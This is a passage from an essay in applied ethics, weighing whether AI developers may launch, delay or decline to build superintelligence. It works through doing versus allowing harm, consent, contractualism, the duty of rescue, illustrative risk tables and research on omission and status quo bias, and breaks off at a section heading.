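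Quinn's reason is that people's bodies belong to them. If others could kill a woman whenever they stood to gain more than she would lose, she would have no real say over her own body, and it would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that people need some strong rights, not that rights against harm should be the strong ones. Fiona Woollard tried to fill this gap by arguing that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may neither damage them nor demand their use. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, illustrates both conditions with a man who may let a child drown if a rescue would cost him his life, but may not push a child into a pond to save himself.

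Jonathan Bennett thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm had no moral weight of its own. On his account, people do harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most would have led to it. How many alternatives fall on each side seems morally irrelevant. Bennett suggested that killing seems worse than letting someone die because killing is usually easier to avoid. This fits the early stages of AI, since a company can avoid building a superintelligence by doing nothing, while building a safe one might take years and billions of dollars. But once the system is finished, launching it is as easy as leaving it alone, so Bennett's explanation gives no reason to treat harm from launching it differently from harm from withholding it.

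Bennett's account also has trouble with cases where several developers are racing. Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots his victim while a second gunman waits to shoot if he hesitates. Most of the things the assassin could have done would still have led to the victim's death, so Bennett's account implies that the assassin merely let the victim die. A developer with rivals close behind could likewise claim that it merely allowed a catastrophe that its own system caused.

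Shelly Kagan, another critic, doubts that anyone can draw the line in a way that both fits ordinary judgements and matters morally. One natural test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the king plainly lets him die rather than kills him. Foot's account gets this case right, because the king didn't start the sequence that led to his brother's hunger.

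### New threats and existing ones

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. A poisoner whose doses have a 20% chance of failing has still killed her victim if he dies. Someone who doesn't water a plant has only allowed it to die, even if its death was guaranteed. So Bostrom's point that everyone now alive will certainly die without superintelligence doesn't make refusing to build it a form of killing. Nor is a builder excused for a catastrophe if its system was probably safe.

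A builder can also expose people to a risk without harming anybody. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the risk and judged it very unlikely, though their report, published in 1946, called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge had gone ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing that the atmosphere could not ignite, and without asking the rest of the world.

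According to Kamm, letting someone die is often easier to justify than killing, because the victim loses only the life he would have had with the agent's help. A patient who dies because developer A refused to build loses years that only A's system would have given him, whereas a healthy person killed by A's system loses years she would have had without A. Kamm also describes a driver taking five people to hospital for snake antivenom when someone blocks the road. The driver may not run that person over, even though the five will die.

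The driver's victim gains nothing from the trip, whereas superintelligence might also save the people it would endanger. The balance of risk and benefit would differ between them, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety research would cut that to 2.5%. Without superintelligence, a patient with heart disease has a 60% chance of dying in those ten years, and a healthy 25-year-old has a 1% chance. The table gives each person's chance of dying before or during the launch.

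| Person | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with heart disease | 10% | 61% |
| Healthy 25-year-old | 10% | 3.5% |

Launching now raises the healthy person's risk by 6.5 percentage points and lowers the patient's by 51.

A puzzle about everyday life shows why it matters whose risk goes up. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything people do may set off a chain of events that kills someone in the distant future. If doing harm is so hard to justify, people should apparently do as little as possible. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports their argument that this problem remains even though a trip to the shops might equally save someone, because doing good has no matching special weight. Charlotte Unruh answers that what matters is whether an action increases anyone's risk, judged in advance. As far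 as anyone can tell, a trip to the shops doesn't. A launch increases the 25-year-old's risk, but the patient can hardly complain that A has increased his.

### Compared with what?

Whether refusing to build "imposes" a risk depends on the baseline. Saying that the launch adds 6.5 points to the healthy person's risk treats waiting as the baseline. Someone who takes the launch as the baseline could say instead that waiting adds 51 points to the patient's risk.

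The simplest baseline for judging harm is the world as it is now. The patient has heart disease and no cure, so refusing to build AI takes nothing from him that he has today. But this baseline gives the wrong answer when events are already under way. If a woman has jumped from a burning building and her enemy pulls away the firefighters' net, she is at that moment as healthy as she was before, but he has harmed her because she was about to land safely.

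So a better baseline is where the world was already heading. Kamm argues that the right comparison is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Colombo objects that this already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. The baseline also has to leave out what A itself was going to do. Otherwise, if A had always intended to launch, A could say that launching made nobody worse off, because the world was already heading for a launch, and no developer could ever impose a risk by sticking to its plan. Once A's plans are left out, A's refusal no longer makes the patient worse off than the baseline.

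The remaining possibility is to compare people's situation with what others owe them. If A owes the patient a cure, A wrongs him by refusing. But this comparison can't show that A owes him a cure, because it already assumes what A owes him.

| Baseline | A launches | A never starts | A stops halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is | Imposes a risk | Imposes nothing | Imposes nothing |
| The world as it was heading, including A's plans | Imposes nothing | Imposes nothing | Makes the patient worse off |
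| The world as it was heading, leaving out A's plans | Imposes a risk | Imposes nothing | Imposes nothing |
| What A owes people | Wrongs those who have a right not to face the risk | Wrongs only those to whom A owes help | Wrongs only those to whom A owes help |

Only the second baseline makes stopping halfway look like an imposition, and it is also the one that excuses every planned launch.

### Developers who stop halfway

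McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), examined people who begin to help and then stop. In one case, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to donate 10% of the man's income to save people in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment. Although he has acted and people will die as a result, he seems only to let them die. In another case, an enemy removes a net that would have caught a falling person, and he seems to kill that person.

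According to McMahan, withdrawing help counts as letting die only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and the help either still depends on that person or isn't yet working.

| What the developer does | McMahan's criteria imply that it |
|---|---|
| Abandons a half-built system | Allows harm |
| Finishes a system but never launches it | Allows harm |
| Switches off a working system that depends on its own servers | Allows harm |
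| Disables a cure that it has already distributed and that works without it | Does harm |
| Disables a protective system that someone else built | Does harm |

Allowing harm can still be a terrible wrong, as when parents don't feed their child. A developer that switched off a system hospitals relied on would bear heavy responsibility, however the table classifies the act.

Philosophers disagree about these cases. Quinn and Bennett count removing a barrier as doing harm, because an action leads to the harm. On their view, a developer that deletes a finished system might do harm, while one that never releases it merely allows harm. This distinction is hard to accept if the patient dies on the same day either way, so McMahan's criteria seem better suited to these cases.

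A developer that stops halfway may also have already made the world more dangerous. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man about to drink from it. She ought to warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an unconscious person lying across the only road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. By the same reasoning, if people have learned how to make pathogens from a developer's earlier models, the developer should help repair the damage before it leaves the field, but it may not launch something that could kill everyone to correct its own mistake.

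### Surgery and consent

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, whether to operate depends partly on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much he values distant years of life and whether a better surgeon might become available. Much of this concerns the patient's own values, so a surgeon has to ask him. The two people in the first table would give different answers, and A can't operate on only one of them. For the 25-year-old, launching now instead of in ten years is like having dangerous surgery early for the other patient's sake.

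Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious person who would probably have agreed. A can't rely on this exception, because most people are conscious and able to answer. Bostrom notes that people can misunderstand their own interests, so their stated wishes may be a poor guide to those interests. Häggström replies that overriding those wishes would be paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects imposing a 95% chance of death on people for the prospect of very long lives.

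Häggström's demand for consent also doesn't depend entirely on the risk of extinction. Even a successful superintelligence would throw labour markets into chaos and transform the rest of society, and he thinks it would be unjust to do that to people without a democratic decision. Consent to one launch wouldn't cover the next, either. If each new system had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 launches.

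Leaving a patient untreated doesn't require his consent the way operating on him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent gives a single patient, who is not an expert, a veto over some interventions even if many doctors disagree. This veto lets him refuse an operation but not demand one. A surgeon can decline to perform an operation she thinks is too dangerous, and nobody needs permission to do other work instead of training as a surgeon.

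A doctor does owe her existing patients more than a stranger would. She should tell them the operation exists and explain why she won't perform it, so they can look elsewhere. Most people have no relationship like this with an AI developer. But a company that had promised treatment to particular people, or persuaded them to give up another treatment, would owe them at least a warning before it stopped.

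### A veto for everyone

A defender of building can reply that dying patients never agreed to wait, so if a launch needs everyone's consent, a delay should need it too. But a developer must either launch or not, and among eight billion people somebody will object to each. If 1,000 people had a say and each independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 0.004%. Requiring everyone's consent to both options would therefore forbid both, although one of them has to happen.

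That makes the requirement incoherent, but it doesn't follow that launching and waiting are morally alike. Any workable rule needs a default for cases where people disagree. In medicine the default is not to operate, and a surgeon who declines doesn't wrong the patient.

Giving everyone a veto over launches alone is coherent, but Häggström accepts that it would amount to a ban. He cites Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, for the view that anything weaker isn't informed consent, because individuals lose the right to opt out. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that medicine usually involves only one patient at a time, which makes an individual veto much more practical. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent from a well-informed public, through elections in which the danger from AI is a central issue.

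A bare-majority rule can treat launching and waiting equally, since whichever gets more than half the votes wins, but a rule requiring the "solid majority" that Häggström wants can't. Suppose a launch needs 60% and gets 55%. The 45% who want to wait get their way. If waiting also needed 60%, neither option would be allowed. His proposal therefore also makes waiting the default. He can defend this by arguing that a launch creates a new threat and may be irreversible, but he can't derive it from consent alone.

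People might also agree to a delay when they can't agree to launch or to refuse forever. Suppose 30% want to launch now, 40% want to launch in ten years and 30% never want to launch. No option has a majority. But if the people at each extreme prefer a ten-year delay to the opposite extreme, the delay beats either alternative 70% to 30% in a head-to-head vote.

### The strongest complaint

Voting adds up different people's claims, which some moral theories forbid. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. As the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen explains, each objection must be an individual's own complaint. On this view, a million people with headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

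Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed a version of this theory for risky choices. It compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. The right choice satisfies the strongest individual claim, and each person's claim depends on what they can expect to gain or lose.

In the example, if reaching safe superintelligence is worth the same to both people, the patient's claim is about eight times as strong as the healthy person's (51 points against 6.5). The *ex ante* view then favours launching now. It would do so even if he were the only such patient on Earth and everyone else were a healthy 25-year-old. Launching now would raise expected deaths from about 280 million to 800 million, but each of the other people would have only a small complaint.

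The result changes if superintelligence could give the patient only five more years, while the 25-year-old has 60 years to lose. He would gain about 2.6 expected years from an early launch and she would lose about 3.9, so her complaint would be stronger. To judge whose complaint is stronger, a contractualist therefore has to decide how much to believe in the enormous lifespans that Bostrom expects.

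*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging complaints *ex post*, by what actually happens to people. Judged this way, a patient who dies while waiting and a healthy person whom AI kills can each complain of losing their life, and neither complaint is discounted because the death was unlikely. Their complaints are then closer in strength, and a contractualist who accepts Woollard's argument can add that being killed is a stronger ground for complaint than not being saved.

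But the *ex post* view, taken strictly, seems to forbid air travel, because a crash might kill someone on the ground, while a ban would only inconvenience each traveller. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. The patient could then complain about living with a dangerous disease for ten years as well as about his death, and the 25-year-old could complain about living under the threat of a launch.

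*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* also distinguishes objective risk, which is real chance, from epistemic risk, which reflects what people don't know. It argues that only objective risk should reduce the weight of a complaint. A finished AI system may already be certain to kill everyone or certain not to, with the 10% reflecting only its developer's ignorance. The developer still has to choose without knowing whether the system is deadly, in which case the 25-year-old's complaint about being killed keeps its full weight, or safe, in which case she has no such complaint.

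All of these comparisons leave out future generations. People who never exist because humanity goes extinct can't raise a complaint, so comparing individual complaints omits what Bostrom in 2003 considered the largest loss.

### Affecting everyone and claiming authority over them

Accusing someone of "choosing on humanity's behalf" can mean that their choice affects everyone, or that they claim the authority to decide for everyone. If A is the only developer able to build superintelligence in time, its refusal affects everyone, including patients who will die without it. In the first sense, then, A is choosing for humanity even if it doesn't want to.

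However, A claims no authority over them. It decides how to use its own staff and computers, and anyone who thinks A is wrong remains free to build. They may not succeed in time, but that doesn't mean A is claiming authority over them, just as a surgeon who retires doesn't claim authority over the patients nobody else can save.

People who object to a launch can't stay out of it, even if the builder can also say that it is only using its own staff and computers. Plato argued against democracy by comparing a good ruler to a physician, to whom the sick must go for treatment. A developer that launches over people's objections because it believes it knows best is acting like Plato's ruler. A developer that refuses to build may be just as sure of its own judgement, but it doesn't impose a launch on anyone.

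This defence covers only a developer's decision to withhold its own work. A government that closes a public laboratory is deciding for the citizens who paid for it and needs their authority to do so. A company that stops building but buys up scarce chips to keep them from its rivals is also blocking others from building.

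## Whether a duty of rescue obliges anyone to build AI

Almost everyone thinks a man who walks past a drowning child does something terrible, even though he claims no authority over her. If dying patients are like the child and an AI developer is like the man, the developer can't excuse its refusal to build AI by saying that it left everyone else free to build it.

### What the duty requires

Peter Singer made the example of the drowning child famous in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he wrote in response to an emergency in Bengal. He proposed a strong principle, that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. His weaker version requires them to prevent only very bad things, and only when this wouldn't sacrifice "anything morally significant". Muddy clothes are not morally significant, so both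 principles require a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and pull the child out. If losing a month's wages is morally significant, only the strong principle could require that sacrifice.

Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when doing so takes only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. He takes earlier rescues into account, so the principle doesn't demand unlimited sacrifice.

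The law often requires less. Under the common law, people have no duty to help someone in danger if they weren't responsible for the injury. Jonathan Turley's blog (2023) discusses this rule in a post about five hikers who left an injured friend in the Grand Canyon after one of them called the sheriff. But many European countries and a few American states punish bystanders who don't help. Germany's criminal code allows up to a year in prison, but only if the bystander could have helped without serious danger and without breaching other important duties.

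Most versions of the duty have four conditions: someone is in grave need, the rescuer is able to help, the burden on the rescuer is tolerable, and the rescue doesn't wrong anyone else.

### The case for a duty to build

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them. Their need is as grave as a drowning child's. A leading developer has the researchers, chips and money to bring those cures closer, and it expects to profit from doing so. If it is wrong to let a child drown to save a suit, it seems much worse to let so many people die when helping them would be profitable.

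The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar accusation in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. According to 404 Media, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was "prevented from existing".

As worded, Andreessen's accusation of murder applies to people who slow AI down, not to a developer that declines to build it. If it were extended to such a developer, almost everyone with spare money would also count as a murderer, because they could have spent it on mosquito nets. The word doesn't fit supporters of a pause either, since they are trying to prevent deaths, while murderers normally intend to kill or don't care whether they do. A commentary in Fortune (2023) raises the question of the lives that AI could end, which the accusation leaves out.

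Philosophers have defended more careful versions of the argument as applied to medical research. John Harris argued in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005) that people should support research, and sometimes volunteer as subjects, because research prevents serious harm and those who benefit from it should do their share. In 2015 Julian Savulescu and colleagues defended gene-editing research on human embryos by arguing that people who deliberately refrain from life-saving research are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. Bostrom makes the most detailed case that existing people would benefit from superintelligence, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to build it, and he writes that his models don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

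### Uncertain cures and distant patients

Nobody knows whether A's work would lead to a cure, but a rescue can be a duty even if it might fail. A strong swimmer should try to reach a drowning child even if he has only a 50% chance of getting there in time. Suppose, for illustration, that A's work has a 1% chance of bringing safe superintelligence forward by a month, and that this would save everyone who would otherwise have died in that month. A would save 51,000 people on average. Anyone who thinks that the duty depends only on expected lives should take this seriously.

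In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political philosopher David Miller rejects the view that the duty of rescue is a duty to save as many people as possible. He imagines an aid worker who sees a drowning child while hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where a famine relief operation will stall without him. Miller thinks the aid worker must save the child and miss the plane, even if more people die as a result. If Miller is right, the aid worker owes the rescue to this particular child, who can demand it from him.

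Miller gives three reasons why being close to the victim normally matters. A nearby rescuer may be the only person who can act in time. The rescuer and the victim encounter each other as human beings. And people who claim control over the space around them should accept some responsibility for what happens in it. None of these reasons connects A with a patient in a distant hospital, unless A is the only developer that could save her. Miller allows that a drone operator who sees someone in danger on camera might have a duty to rescue them if nobody else has a drone in the area.

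Singer would answer that distance makes no moral difference, and the patient's death is no less bad for being far away. Miller replies that a duty to help anyone in danger, anywhere, could leave people with very little freedom. This is a good reason not to force an individual engineer to work on AI. It is a weaker reason to excuse a company worth billions of dollars, which could do a great deal for distant patients and still have plenty of choices left.

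### Other rescuers and other rescues

Miller thinks that when several bystanders could save a drowning swimmer, the duty belongs first to the group, which must share the work fairly. In his example, Alice tries to organise the people on a beach, but they ignore her. She has a strong moral reason to rescue the swimmer alone, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but she doesn't owe it to the swimmer as a matter of justice. Similarly, even if humanity has a duty to develop new cures, it has never assigned A the task of building superintelligence. A could still have a strong reason to build it if every other capable developer refused.

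People also don't have to put themselves in a position to carry out rescues. Miller calls someone who avoids dangerous places so that he won't have to rescue anyone "something of a moral louse", but thinks he breaches no duty to the people he might have saved. Someone who could found an AI company but becomes a teacher instead doesn't deserve even that criticism.

The duty becomes stronger as the work advances. Suppose A has finished a system, has excellent evidence that it is safe, and could cure cancer by releasing it with little sacrifice. If nobody else can provide the cure, A is like a strong swimmer beside the pond, and withholding the system would be seriously wrong. A duty to release a safe cure is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to build a superintelligence that might produce one.

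The condition about cost is harder to use as an excuse for not building AI. *How Much for the Child?* (Barry 2012) defends the view that people ordinarily have to make only a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child who is dying in front of them. Building superintelligence costs billions of dollars, which is far more than moderate, but a company that expects to earn the money back may face no net cost. A researcher who would have to give up a career she loves has a better excuse than her employer.

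A company could also use the money to save lives in other ways. GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for roughly $5,000, mostly by preventing diseases such as malaria. At that price, $1 billion would save about 200,000 people without any risk of human extinction. Miller argues that someone who can save only one of two people doesn't wrong the other, so a company that spends its money on vaccines or narrower medical AI doesn't wrong the people whom superintelligence might have saved. Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple replied similarly to Harris in 2007, arguing that taking part in research is one way of fulfilling a general duty to help others, and that people may choose a different way.

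A defender of building can object that no vaccine will stop ageing. If superintelligence were certain to stop ageing safely, mosquito nets would be a poor substitute, and a company that could build it would have a very strong reason to do so. The comparison then depends mainly on how dangerous superintelligence is.

### Endangering bystanders

Launching superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including healthy people, whereas someone who rescues a drowning child risks only himself. If the risk from a launch is more than negligible, it is morally significant, and Singer's weak principle does not require a launch. His strong principle might, but only if what a launch puts at risk matters much less than the lives it would save.

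Philippa Foot described two rescues in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In both, rescuers in a jeep are hurrying to save five people from the rising tide. In the first, they learn of another person who needs help elsewhere, and they may leave him to die because they can't save everyone. In the second, he is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and Foot thought they may not drive over him to reach the five. One person dies and five live in each case, but the rescuers would kill him only in the second.

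Courts have also been reluctant to let people kill a few to save many. *Homicide by Necessity* (Cohan, 2006) contrasts their decisions with a philosophical view that killing a few is better than letting many die when there is no other option. Two shipwrecked English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy after weeks adrift in a lifeboat. They argued that the boy would probably have died anyway and that all of them would otherwise have starved, but an English court convicted them of murder in 1884.

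The sailors killed the boy deliberately, whereas a developer would only risk killing people, so we can learn little from the case about how much risk is acceptable. But Bostrom observes that everyone now alive will die without superintelligence, and the case does count against treating that as enough to justify the risk, because someone who is going to die anyway still has a right not to be killed.

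Ambulances are a better example for the builder. They run red lights and exceed speed limits, which endangers other people on the road. Most people accept this because the added danger is small and anyone might need an ambulance one day. A rescue can therefore justify putting bystanders at some risk. But ambulance drivers work under public rules, and American states generally require them to drive with due regard for other people's safety. A driver who had a 10% chance of killing someone at every junction would not be allowed to keep driving, however ill the patient was.

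### When the rescued are also the endangered

Now suppose a rescue endangers the people it is meant to save. A ferry with 100 people aboard is sinking, and they will all drown unless a helicopter reaches them. The attempt has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills everyone. The pilot should try, because the attempt gives each passenger a much better chance of surviving.

If the only alternative to launching superintelligence were never launching it, humanity would be in much the same position. But suppose the pilot could cut the risk of an accident to 2% by waiting an hour for the wind to drop. One passenger is too weak to survive the wait, but the other 99 could. Leaving immediately leads to ten deaths on average, and waiting leads to about three. The helicopter still rescues the same people it endangers, but only the weak passenger benefits from leaving immediately, and the others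 face an extra risk of eight percentage points for his sake.

The same is true of launching superintelligence a day earlier. It would save at most the 170,000 people who would have died that day, or one in 48,000 of the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive. Everyone else would get the benefits a day sooner, but would have lived to see them anyway.

If the earlier launch raises the risk of extinction by Δp, it causes more deaths than it prevents when

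Δp × 8.2 billion > 170,000

which is true for any Δp above about 0.002 percentage points. This illustrative calculation counts only people alive today. It doesn't matter whether superintelligence would let people live for 100 years or 1,400, because the people who die from hurrying would lose the same long lives that the others gain.

The calculation's assumptions favor the builder. New medicines would take time to reach people, and if the earlier launch saved only a tenth of the 170,000, the limit would fall to 0.0002 points. The limit would also fall if we treated killing as worse than letting die, or if we counted future generations.

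Bostrom offers a good reason against giving the 170,000 less weight on the grounds that most of them are old. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. The treatment would let either of them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time.

The limit of 0.002 points applies only to the part of the risk that another day of work would remove. Most published estimates of AI risk are far larger, but they describe the whole risk. The philosopher Émile Torres cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-ten chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of annihilation. If the whole risk of extinction is 10%, waiting a day saves lives only if it removes at least 1/4,800 of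 that risk.

### When the duty favours waiting

Holding back can also save lives, by making AI safer. The table compares the expected lives saved by a day of waiting with the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented that day. The figures are illustrative and assume that nobody else launches in the meantime.

| AI risk today | Fall in AI risk | Expected lives saved by a day of waiting | Deaths from other causes that day |
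|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | halves every five years | 1.6 million | 170,000 |
| 10% | halves every five years | 311,000 | 170,000 |
| 1% | halves every five years | 31,000 | 170,000 |
| 10% | 1% of its level each year | 23,000 | 170,000 |

In the first two rows, a developer who wants to save as many people as possible should wait. In the last two, the developer should launch, unless it gives extra weight to future generations or to the people it would endanger. Anyone who argues that 170,000 deaths a day create a duty to build has to show that humanity's situation is more like the last two rows.

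Safety research could itself be a form of rescue. Lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 820,000 expected lives, about as many as die worldwide in five days. An engineer who feels obliged to help dying patients could do this work without endangering anybody, as long as it doesn't mainly help careless developers launch sooner.

A developer also has a duty not to endanger people, which gives it a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on rescue. Hardship to the developer limits this duty much less than it limits a duty of rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* notes that people may have to obey a duty not to kill even if they die as a result. A company doesn't have to bankrupt itself to develop a cure, but it would have to hold back a dangerous system even if launching it were the only way to avoid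 bankruptcy.

### A duty, a permission and a right to proceed

A may be permitted to build AI even without a duty to build it. People may do many useful things they don't have to do, such as training as a surgeon or developing a vaccine. Whether A may launch a system depends mainly on what the launch would do to everyone else. A might have every right, though no duty, to build a narrow medical tool, but neither a right nor a duty to launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone.

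Other people can also have a duty not to interfere, even if they have no duty to help. Someone who can't swim doesn't have to jump into the pond, but he mustn't hold back a swimmer who is about to save the child. But a bystander may stop Foot's rescuers from driving their jeep over the man on the road, even though the five people they are on their way to save will drown. Andreessen's accusation against people who slow AI down therefore assumes that developers are more like the swimmer than the driver.

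## Omission bias, status quo bias and the reversal test

People who oppose building superintelligence may have good moral reasons for treating a launch and a refusal differently, or they may dislike action and change. Omission bias is judging a harmful act, without good reason, to be worse than an omission that does as much harm or more. Status quo bias is preferring an option because it keeps things as they are. If these biases explain most of the opposition, it deserves less weight.

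### Refusing a safer vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked students about an imaginary flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects kill some children, not necessarily the ones the flu would have killed. Anyone who wants as few children as possible to die should accept a vaccine that kills up to nine in 10,000.

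In the first experiment, 53 students said how many deaths the vaccine could cause before the government should stop making it compulsory. Only 9% accepted nine deaths or more, and 23% wouldn't accept any. Some of them may have objected to compulsion, but students in the second experiment were just as reluctant when they decided for their own child. On average, the highest risk they accepted was about 5.5 deaths in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills six in 10,000 and leave the child exposed to a flu that kills ten. One student admitted that feeling more responsible for a death from the vaccine "sounds strange, I know".

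When the students read that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway, 47% accepted the maximum risk. Much of their reluctance to vaccinate was therefore about killing children who would otherwise have lived.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the question. When 40 students could write down any number, they said, on average, that the flu would have to kill 2,584 children in 100,000 before they would give a vaccine that killed 10. A few very high answers could produce an average that large. Ritov and Baron also write that most people in their studies showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, where 80% would accept only fewer than nine deaths from the vaccine.

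### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested moral judgements with a story about a tennis player, John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. He wants his opponent to get ill in both endings, but 65% of the 57 students rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a story about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent, 68% rated the silence as less bad.

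The effect was smaller in a follow-up in which John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it himself. Of the 33 people who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, ten still thought recommending the dressing was worse. The experimenters had changed other details too, so clearer intentions may not explain the whole drop.

In another experiment, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, while the treatment had a 15% chance. In 13% of their answers, people rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the experimenters swapped the two risks, people rated the treatment above the safer option of doing nothing in only 2% of answers. So a minority preferred the more dangerous option because it required no action.

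The main critics of this research, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, question in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* whether the vaccine studies show a bias towards omission at all. They think researchers should ask people whether they would vaccinate, instead of making them balance one probability against another. They and others have also doubted whether the effect appears when each person sees only one version of a story and can't compare the endings.

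Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested this on 313 Americans, using the stories about John and the witness. Each person read one ending of each story. People still rated harmful acts as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who read about an act would give a harsher rating than someone who read about an omission about 62% of the time. But they also thought the person who acted had intended the harm more, which would be a good reason to judge him more harshly. And they expected slightly more regret after a harmful omission than after a harmful act, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested.

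*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The bias was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had been more likely to publish positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. Omission bias is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

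### Keeping what already exists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that most of the money was already in a particular investment, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. If a fraction N of the students chose an option when nothing was in place, the fraction who chose it when it was already in place was roughly

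0.17 + 0.83 × N

and when a different option was in place it was 0.83 × N. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59% to 41% in favour of whichever one already existed.

In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous official had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. His decision influenced theirs, though they didn't just copy it.

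In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in choices about safety budgets, investments and jobs, but little or none in choices about the colour of a car. Suppose 25% of people would choose an option when something else is the status quo. Based on the effects in the second group, making that option the status quo would raise the figure to between 32% and 47% for investments, and to between 37% and 61% for jobs. The original study was also too small to measure these effects precisely.

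Xiao and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined the trouble of switching even when the question didn't mention it. Someone who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends, whereas a customer can change the colour of a car before delivery by telling the dealer. If people did imagine such trouble, some of the apparent status quo bias is sensible caution about change.

### The reversal test

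It is hard to tell sensible caution from bias when nobody knows the consequences of a change. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to tell them apart in *The reversal test*, a paper about human enhancement. Their main example is a safe technology that would make people more intelligent.

The test applies to someone who thinks that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad overall. If she thinks that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, she has to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Alignment Forum's *Reversal test* quotes the reasoning behind this, which is that very few of the many values a quantity can take are better than the values on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

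Sometimes there is a good reason to keep the present value. Evolution may have adapted people to it. Moving to a better value may take more money or effort than it is worth, or carry too great a risk of unexpected harm. The benefits may also go to people other than those who bear the burdens, or to people who would not otherwise exist. Someone who gives a convincing reason of this kind has passed the reversal test, and the remaining disagreement is about the facts.

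The double reversal test is for someone who still opposes a change in either direction. Suppose a chemical in the water supply will make everyone less intelligent. Doctors can offset this with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence, and most people would want it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident unless doctors reverse the treatment. Anyone who thinks they shouldn't reverse it has a strong, though not conclusive, reason to think that raising intelligence would have been good even without the chemical.

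Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that the reversal test attacks a straw man. In his view, a human being is not a set of separate quantities to be adjusted one at a time without regard to the person's history. Christian Weidemann argued that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question, which is often whether the benefits of a change outweigh the burdens of making it. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argued that preferring the status quo can be fully rational, because people may have reason to cherish valuable things that already exist even when something better could replace them.

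### Applying the test to the pace of AI

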